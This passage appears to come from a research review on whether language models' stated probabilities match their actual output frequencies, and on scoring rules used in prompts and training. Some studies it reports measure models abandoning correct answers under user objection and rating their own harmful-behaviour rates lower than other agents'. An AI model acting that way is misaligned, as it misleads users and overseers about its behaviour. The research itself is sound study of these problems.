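Real models showed the same order in 14 of 15 configurations (a configuration is a model and a way of running it): the estimate with the largest weight moved furthest in the expected direction, followed by the weighted average and then the equal average. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the exception was OLMo 2 7B. The weights therefore aren't arbitrary, because models tend to put more weight on estimates that respond to the new sentence. But the order is roughly one finding, since a weighted average usually falls between the estimate with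 the largest weight and the equal average.

The result can't show whether the weights are calibrated. The scenes come from a collection of sentences people wrote to strengthen or weaken a statement, and the collection records only the direction of each sentence's effect. A model that jumps from 60% to 100% on weak evidence moves further than one that goes to 70%, but may well be less accurate. Jhang therefore makes no claim about how far the estimates should have moved.

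Knowing whether the statement was true wouldn't be enough to test the weights either. If the estimates are p_k and their weights are w_k, the model's overall probability is Σ_k w_k p_k. Putting half the weight on 20% and half on 80% gives 50%, and so does putting all the weight on 50%. A scoring rule applied to the overall probability therefore gives both reports the same score, whether or not the statement is true. To test the weights, a researcher could ask for a single estimate in many separate runs and compare how often the model gives each estimate with the weight it assigned to that estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* repeats each condition only once, for 20 of its 240 scenes, which is far too few repeats for this test.

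Single estimates often fall at the ends of the scale. Asking for five estimates instead reduced the share at or below 5% or at or above 95% by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in every configuration. It also usually made the answers less sensitive to the new sentence. The weighted average moved up to 13.7 points less than a single estimate did, although in one configuration it moved half a point more. In tests with OpenAI models, leaving the weights out of the prompt roughly halved the spread of the five estimates, so the request for weights affects which candidates the model writes down, as it does in verbalised sampling.

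### Human populations as the target

Survey researchers and behavioural scientists want weights that describe how people answer. They can ask a model to state the distribution of answers in a population, or have it answer many times as different people and count the results. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2025 finding by Meister and colleagues that distributions stated in words were closer to real opinion than those computed from the model's token probabilities.

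*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models predict people's behaviour in economic games and their answers to personality questionnaires. The test data include 12,685 decisions by 6,279 players and 6,000 questionnaire answers. In the main experiments, each model predicted one person or decision at a time, and the researchers compared the spread of its predictions with the spread among people. General-purpose models predicted the average fairly well, but their predictions varied too little. Models trained on records of human behaviour reproduced more of the variation but were often worse at predicting individuals.

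Huang and colleagues also had models state the population's distribution directly. The stated distributions tended to be more accurate than the simulated ones, except in models trained on behavioural data. This exception makes sense because simulations are inaccurate mainly because their answers vary too little, and those models already give more varied answers.

Comparisons with human populations also put a lower limit on how far a model's stated weights are from its own answers. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's simulated survey answers were an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the population's answers, while its written percentages were 0.22 away. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the percentages must have been at least 0.24 from the simulated answers on average, though no one compared the two directly. By the same inequality, if training on behavioural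 data brings a model's simulated answers close to the population, and its stated weights are close too, the answers and weights must be close to each other.

Larger sets of options make stated distributions more attractive but harder to check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks models to spread probability over 300 US airports as travel destinations, and tests whether its findings hold for restaurants and products. One reply gives all 300 weights, and repeating the request shows how much they vary between replies. Estimating the same distribution by counting single answers takes far more runs. If a model chose evenly among the airports, the shares from 1,000 runs would have a total variation distance of about 0.22 from the true frequencies, and 10,000 runs would reduce it to about 0.07. A model that keeps naming the same few airports needs far fewer runs.

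### Weights as the chance of being right

When a question has one correct answer, users often read the weights as the chance that each candidate is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave 300 factual questions to nine models. The candidate with the highest weight was correct for 33% of the questions on average, and at least one of the five candidates was correct for 45%. The test used the weights only to rank the candidates, so it doesn't show whether the weights were calibrated.

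Studies that did check this, reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?*, got mixed results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found that the weights for competing answers often add up to more than 1, so they can't all be right. In *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang (2026) examine how much such results depend on how researchers ask for confidence.

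Sampling frequencies can also serve as confidence ratings. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares them with stated probabilities in models that share their probabilities while working together. For GPT-4.1 mini, sampling frequencies were better calibrated than stated probabilities. The reverse was true for GPT-5.4 nano, whose sampling frequencies were more overconfident. These results measure calibration against the truth, but they also imply that the two sets of numbers differed within each model, since identical numbers would have been equally well calibrated.

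## Experiments on models predicting their own outputs

Only a few studies ask a model to forecast its own answers and then check the forecast against them. Some ask for one property of a single answer, some ask for a description of all the likely answers, and a few ask how often the model will give a particular answer. Most of these studies also test whether another model could have made the same forecast.

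### Training models to answer hypothetical questions

Later work most often starts from an experiment in *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder and colleagues showed a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked what the second character of its response would be. They also asked whether its answer would be an even number or would favour the wealth-seeking option. They asked about properties because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the word "suppose" in the question and just respond to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

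Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common property. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, paired with the correct answers, and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The training examples might simply have taught GPT-4o what sort of answers it tends to give. To check, Binder and colleagues compared self-prediction with *cross-prediction*, in which a second model is trained on the same number of examples about the first and then predicts the first model's answers. The table gives the accuracy of two models after this training.

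| Forecaster | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own outputs better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after about 10,000 examples.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

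Binder and colleagues also tested calibration, which is the part of their study closest to stated weights. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of runs, so a calibrated model asked about the second letter should say "a" 70% of the time. The study took 1,000 prompts and ran each prompt and its hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1. For Llama's second letters in lists of animals, the mean absolute deviation between forecast and actual frequencies was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it. For a cross-trained GPT-4o, the deviation was 21.3 points.

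The improvement is surprising because the training used only each model's most likely answer, which contained no information about how often the alternatives came up. On other properties, though, Llama gained less. The model's forecast was the share of 20 runs in which it said "a", so it was itself a sampling frequency, not a probability the model wrote down. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the property. If so, the sampler would make the forecasts vary in the same way as the answers, and nothing in the process would need to represent the number 0.7. Writing "0.7" takes a further step, which this experiment didn't test.

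Self-prediction also failed when the outputs were long. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would drop an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and a cross-trained GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

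### Comparing a model with its near-copies

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted it better, even without access to Llama's internal state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this possibility with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them.

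For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The first, direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. For the second, they asked the model which sentence is better English, presenting the pair in both orders, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should track those probabilities more closely than they track the probabilities of a near-copy of the model.

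They found no such effect. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's replies correlated with its own probabilities about as well as with those of closely related models. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. A model's replies and probabilities both picked the grammatical sentence most of the time, but they didn't agree well with each other. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

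This result conflicts with *Looking Inward* less than it seems to. Song, Mahowald and Hu only prompted their models, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did badly before fine-tuning. Training may teach a model to use information it already has but doesn't normally report. Song, Mahowald and Hu also asked a different kind of question. "Which is the better English sentence?" is about English, and a model can answer it correctly while ignoring its own probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answers about language are a poor guide to its string probabilities, but it doesn't show how well a model would report those probabilities if asked.

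Song, Mahowald and Hu established that a fair comparison needs a similar model. The 2024 study didn't include a near-copy of Llama trained to predict Llama, so some of Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o could come from similarity.

### SelfReflect and summaries of possible answers

A list of weighted answers is one way to describe a distribution, and a sentence such as "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille" is another. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, built a test for descriptions of either kind. It starts from a definition of a perfect summary. Let A₁, …, A_N be answers that a model has already given to a question, B its next answer, and S a summary of the earlier ones. The summary is ideal if

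I(A₁, …, A_N ; B) = I(S ; B)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the colour example, someone who reads "red 70, blue 20, green 10" can forecast the next answer as well as someone who reads the full log of 100 answers. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. If a summary falls short, the information lost equals the expected score gap, under the logarithmic rule, between a forecast based on the summary and one based on the log.

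Calculating this for whole sentences is impractical, so Kirchhof and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it is enough to compare predictions of single missing words. The test has four steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question from the model, and get its summary separately.
2. Sample another answer and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
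3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities.

In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the answers. If all wrong words count as equally wrong, the distance is about 0.10. The final score averages these distances over every informative word in 50 further answers to each question. The questions come from three factual collections, with 1,000 from each.

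The metric works well for comparing methods. It scored a good summary higher than one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and higher than one that left out some possibilities or details in 93.2%. It is less exact about numbers on a single question. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could calculate the error in stated percentages directly, its ranking of summaries correlated at 0.65 with the true ranking.

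Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models. The table shows five of them. Scores are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The first column is the score for giving the model's single most likely answer as the "summary".

| Model | Single answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning about the options | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
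| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |

A model's summary of its possible answers usually described its output distribution less well than a single answer did. Summaries did better for Ministral and two very small Qwen models, but by no more than two points. Models trained to reason did no better. Summaries improved clearly only when the model could read a sample of its own answers, and ten answers worked nearly as well as 20. On one set of questions, summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 90 when people wrote them and 88 when the model wrote them from its samples, so the models can write good summaries if they can see samples of their answers.

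The single answer is a hard baseline to beat because many of the questions had only one likely answer. Gemma 3 27B always gave the same answer to 71% of the questions, and for those the single answer is already the ideal summary. Much of the failure came from summaries that expressed uncertainty when the sampled answers showed none. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries listed several possibilities 67% of the time when its sampled answers all agreed, compared with 85% when they differed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the real spread, which slightly overstates the result given the 18-point difference.

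The invented possibilities had some value. Summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer more often than single answers did (74.1% versus 71.3%, as graded by a model), although they were a worse guide to the model's own output. The same confusion between what is true and what the model will output affects stated weights.

Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries of its own samples. The model improved on the questions it had trained on but not on new ones, so it had probably memorised the summaries.

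### Asking for a rate and then sampling

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) comes closest to comparing stated weights with sampling frequencies. In one of its nine tasks, the model reads a prompt and estimates how often a certain feature would appear if it answered many times. The researchers then sample its answers and count how often the feature appears.

One prompt asked for a Python function that finds the deepest level of nested parentheses. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would call any of a list of built-in functions at 0.92, explaining that nearly everyone would use *max* here. Only one of its five programs called one. If the true rate were 0.92, a sample of five would include one or fewer such programs about once in 5,000 tries. Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it can't be assumed to be typical. The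 model's explanation is still informative because it describes how programmers usually solve the problem and uses nothing specific to Claude.

The benchmark scores each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference from the measured rate. Six models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.767 on this task. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would score at least 0.75, because that answer is never off by more than 0.5. By default, the benchmark also counts an answer in the wrong format as a complete miss, which may account for some of the error. Rewording the question made almost no difference.

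In other tasks, models predict whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same. Across all nine tasks, Zeng and colleagues measured each model's improvement over a simple rule that ignores the individual example. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved on the rule by 0.147, while perfect forecasts could improve on it by at most 1.

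Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour across whole situations. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each school or university subject, then asked the model to predict those rates. They tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and counted some models twice, with and without reasoning.

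The controls are the most useful part of the study. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about "capable AI agents in general" as well as about itself, and they checked whether other models' forecasts about themselves matched its behaviour as well as its own forecasts did. The table gives the forecasts' average correlations with the model's measured rates over nine tests of behaviour.

| What the forecaster sees | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
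|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The 0.35 makes the other models look somewhat better than they are, because it comes from an average of several forecasts, and averaging removes noise. A cleaner comparison uses one model's forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

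On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time in every subject. The frontier models were no better at this kind of self-report than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

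A model's forecasts based on the exact questions may contain a little information specific to that model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behave, these forecasts still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own rates. But the model may have used something in the questions that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect, so the correlation isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge.

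Neither study asks a model for a full list of candidate answers with weights and then counts how often the model gives each one. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) includes both the percentages a model writes for the options in multiple-choice surveys and its token probabilities for them. It notes that the written percentages need not match the model's behaviour, but its aim is to predict human opinion. Direct tests of stated weights against sampling frequencies are therefore scarce, and the two studies of rates do not cover newer models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

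### Self-knowledge or knowledge of typical answers

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. For a language model, the equivalent would be a report that depends on internal states an outsider can't see.

A model's accurate forecast of its own answers is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because language models give such similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. A model that gives oak a weight of 0.95 would probably be right about most other models as well as itself.

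A model could not predict its own answers well just by knowing how often words occur in text. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one, among all the answers they gave, that occurs most often in text. If the models had answered in proportion to word frequency, their most common answer would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. To predict itself well, a model has to know how assistants answer, and recent training text contains many examples.

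Prompts are informative when a model answers them differently from other models. Asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs, while the usual answer was cheddar. If it gave gouda a weight near 1, general knowledge of language models would poorly explain that forecast. Parikh didn't ask for such forecasts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies the same idea to predicting from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. It restricts the comparison with an outside model to questions on which models differ, because otherwise the outside model can succeed just by recognising which questions are hard for all models.

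Several recent results count against privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The models trained to predict each other did as well as those trained to predict themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. They did find an advantage for self-prediction between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but only on some tasks.

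Other studies suggest the opposite. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. The advantage appeared in every family tested, including Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning to draw on. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without fine-tuning on tasks such as predicting the fifth word of their own response. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than their peers did (p = 0.021).

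In a task involving probabilities, Naphade and colleagues used ten runs to estimate how often a model chooses each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning. They then had the model predict, without reasoning, its eventual choice. For GPT-5.2, these predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were. This might be self-knowledge, but it could also come from caution, because the comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily. If reasoning splits a model's choices evenly, an immediate answer that gives one side 99% has a divergence of 1.6 nats, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of zero. A prompt that merely made the model less certain would therefore look like self-knowledge on hard dilemmas.

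*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, argues that models predict their own outputs better than other models can predict them, because each model has access to the concepts it has learned, but that this doesn't show that models are aware of how they process anything. On this reading, a model predicts its answer by partly producing it, as a person might find out what they would say by starting to say it.

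*Looking Inward* found that models had an advantage in predicting their own short answers to a single prompt, but not in predicting whether they would give in to objections, which is the kind of behaviour Blandfort and Pawar measured. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a property of one answer because that property can be present in the computation that produces the answer, whereas a rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation.

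By this argument, the colour prompt is a favourable case for self-prediction. If the model answers with one token and no reasoning, a single pass through the network produces the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model could in principle learn to state them. If it reasons first, no single pass produces the frequencies of its answers, so it would have to estimate them from general knowledge or from a record of its earlier answers.

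## Scoring rules applied to language models by instruction and by training

Researchers and developers use scoring rules on language models in three ways. To try to change the probabilities a model states, they can tell it in a prompt that a rule will grade them, or use the rule to compute its reward during training. They can also use the rule only to measure probabilities the model has already stated.

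### Telling a model that it will be scored

Participants in the laboratory experiments could lose their chance of a prize by reporting badly, but a model told in a chat prompt that it will be scored loses nothing by writing a bad probability. Its parameters stay the same whatever it writes, and often nobody calculates the score. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that researchers can safely assume people want more money, but have no similar basis for assuming what a language model prefers.

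The sentence can still change the answer, because it is part of the text the model reads. It might lead a model to imitate careful forecasters, or make clear that the number should be a probability and not a loose rating. If developers have trained the model with a similar reward, it may have learned to answer differently when a prompt mentions a score. The sentence could also make answers worse, as telling people the full payment details does.

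Yamin and colleagues tested whether naming a scoring rule changes models' answers to medical questions. Their standard prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. A second version added that squared error would determine the model's loss. When they repeated the standard prompt, the answers had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the model, so two independent answers would differ by about 0.14 (root mean square) from noise alone. Naming the rule changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 by only 0.07 to 0.11, which is no more than that noise. It changed Llama 4 Scout's by 0.22, so the added sentence did affect that model, but the comparison doesn't show whether its answers became more accurate.

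An improper rule would better test whether a model responds to the incentive. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a prompt that names absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. But the prompt also includes a request for the model's best probability estimate, which conflicts with that incentive. Their table of prompt effects covers only squared error.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a more detailed prompt. It gives the score as 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't, and states that the model earns the highest expected score by reporting its true subjective probability. They used this wording for every probability in their tests of existing models, so those tests can't show what effect the wording has. When they later trained models with the quadratic rule, their prompt asked for a probability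 without mentioning a score.

### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Researchers who have no way to reward a model for honesty can still check whether its stated probabilities fit its decisions. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying, and repeated each case five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

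If a stated probability sums up what the model knows about a patient's condition, the model's diagnosis should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 30% of each group are ill, the diagnoses add no information. If 45% of the 40 are ill but only 20% of the other 60, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated 30% left out.

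As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that suit ill patients better. To test this *monotonicity*, Yamin and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by stated probability and gave each of the three actions a value between 0 and 1, so that each group had an average value. For example, let ruling out the disease count as 0, deferring as 0.5 and diagnosing it as 1. A model that chooses these in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases in one group, and in 40%, 30% and 30% in the next, has averages of 0.20 and 0.45. The researchers chose the values that made the smallest rise from one group to the next as large as possible, and counted a violation if that rise was still negative.

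The table averages the results over the four datasets. The middle column shows how much a prediction of the patient's condition improves when it uses the model's decision as well as its stated probability.

| Model | Fall in squared prediction error | Smallest rise between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
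| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.07 |

For all 16 combinations of model and dataset, a strict statistical test rejected the hypothesis that decisions add no information. The practical effect was often small, and the decision clearly improved predictions in only eight combinations. The largest improvement, about 30%, was for Llama on diabetes. Monotonicity clearly held in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

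Random variation may explain part of the failure. If a model's stated probabilities for the same patient vary by 0.1 between runs, each one is a noisy version of its typical answer. A decision from a separate run can then add information just because its noise is different. Averaging several stated probabilities before the test would reduce this problem.

Yamin and colleagues showed that passing both tests means only that some roughly rational decision-maker, with some set of preferences, could hold the model's stated beliefs and make the same choices. It wouldn't prove that the model believes what it reports, because a model that misreported consistently could also pass.

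Sun and colleagues removed the uncertainty about preferences by stating the loss from each mistake. Their method splits the avoidable loss from a decision into a part due to the stated probability and a part due to not acting on it. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed case a loss of 7, so the model should raise the alarm whenever the probability exceeds 30%. The true probability is 40%, but the model states 20%. If it acted on that number, it would stay silent, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, compared with 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for raising the alarm. The first part, the *belief loss*, is therefore 1.0. If the model raises the alarm anyway, it makes the right decision, and the second part is −1.0.

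They tested this on invented tables of data. A model had to estimate the probability of an outcome from the data, then make a decision under each of nine pairs of costs. The table shows results for the hardest version, where each case had five features. Losses are given as fractions of the cost of the worst mistake.

| Model | Total loss | Belief loss | Loss from not acting on the stated belief |
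|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.5's decisions consistent with its stated probabilities but didn't make those probabilities more accurate. Gemini's decisions were slightly better than its stated probabilities implied.

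A model's decisions across the nine pairs of costs can also imply a probability, even without a stated one. A model that raises the alarm when the threshold is 40% or lower, but not when it is 50% or higher, acts as if the probability were between 40% and 50%. With five features, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a single switching point like this in every case. Llama had one in 56% of cases and Qwen in 45%. In the remaining cases, no single probability could explain the decisions, so no stated probability could have matched them.

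Some of the belief loss comes from an ambiguity in the task. The true probability depended only on how many of the five features were present, but the prompt didn't mention this, so a model could reasonably look only at earlier cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues used the frequencies in those cases as the correct answer, the average total loss was 25% lower.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

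A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. Its probability that a patient has diabetes, for instance, should equal the average of its probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. Yamin and colleagues found that language models usually broke this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical model trained on the same data. The models whose probabilities best fitted their decisions weren't necessarily the most consistent.

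*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested several such rules on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Each of 160 texts had exactly one of three labels. The researchers asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen's written probabilities. When the researchers instead used Qwen's probabilities of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", the average error was 0.293. By that measure, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

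Such a test puts a lower limit on a model's errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If the true probability is q and the model states s for the event and n for its opposite, then

(s − q) + (n − (1 − q)) = s + n − 1

The two errors must therefore add up to at least the difference between the sum and 1. For Qwen's written probabilities, the average error is at least 0.061 per answer. The same check works for a model's forecasts of its own output, without sampling any answers. If a model gives "red" a weight of 0.7 and "any colour except red" a weight of 0.6, at least one of the weights is wrong.

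Consistent weights can still be wrong, like those in the colour example. Qwen's written probabilities missed the rule by more than 0.1 in fewer pairs than Jev's (12% compared with 19%), partly because 70% of Qwen's were 0.05 or 0.95. Such extreme probabilities can satisfy the rule exactly while giving little information about how uncertain each case is.

Jev's probabilities also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, an error in the direction that support theory predicts for people. They always added up to 1 when Jev chose among the labels in a single question. Anyone combining weights from separate questions into one distribution should therefore check their total first.

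### Scoring rules as training rewards

Using a scoring rule as the reward in training does change a model's parameters. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The effect is similar to that of a payment, even if the model has no desires.

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state its confidence c and subtracted the quadratic loss:

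reward = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence is c = p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its true chance of being right.

The correctness term is essential because, under the quadratic loss alone, a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores as well as a certainly right answer stated with full confidence. The logarithmic rule is unsuitable even with the correctness term. The expected reward for an honest report is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer but −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. An answer must be about 65% likely to be correct to score higher than a deliberately wrong one.

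Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions whose supporting text was sometimes incomplete. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Quadratic loss | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
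| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and quadratic rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward reduced accuracy very little and greatly improved calibration, though confidence was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tests. Most of the fall in quadratic loss came from lowering confidence overall. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a loss of 0.235, so only the further drop to 0.21 came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

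Other papers have built on this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the reward as background for training models to reason about distributions. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the quadratic rule in fine-tuning. Its loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being correct, so the ideal model would state the same number every time.

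Every strictly proper rule rewards honest forecasts most, but training stops before a model reaches that ideal. Turtel and colleagues compared five rules by training GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and testing the resulting models on 965 others. The last column gives the chance that a forecaster rates an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't.

| Rule used in training | Quadratic loss | Calibration error | Correct ranking |
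|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Emphasis near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

The logarithmic rule puts more weight on errors about unlikely events than the quadratic rule does, so the two rules can push the model in different directions even when the forecasts are the same.

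Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each rule, the logarithmic rule gave a slightly lower average quadratic loss than the quadratic rule (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the ranking results were identical. A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more stable difference, with the quadratic rule producing forecasts that were more informative about the outcomes and the logarithmic rule producing less noisy ones.

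Training a model to state better probabilities doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to estimate the chance of severe hail, with a reward based on the squared distance from the true probability. Belief loss fell by 0.125. The total loss from the model's decisions fell by 0.111 when it could see its stated probability while deciding, but by only 0.024 when it decided in a separate conversation. Rewarding only the decisions reduced total loss by 0.184 in separate conversations, but belief loss by just 0.020. Splitting the training between the two tasks improved both, by 0.159 and 0.136.

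### Training a model to agree with itself

Most training scores each answer on its own. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose also scoring how consistent a model's answers to related prompts are. For example, a model's answer to a factual question shouldn't change when the user mentions a preferred answer. The training objective is the average of a *consistency function* φ, which takes several prompts and answers and returns a higher number when they agree. One of the answers can be a description of the model's own behaviour.

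Their proposal for calibration has the model state, before answering, the probability c that it will answer correctly. The trainer then samples N answers and rewards c with a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic rule, the reward could be

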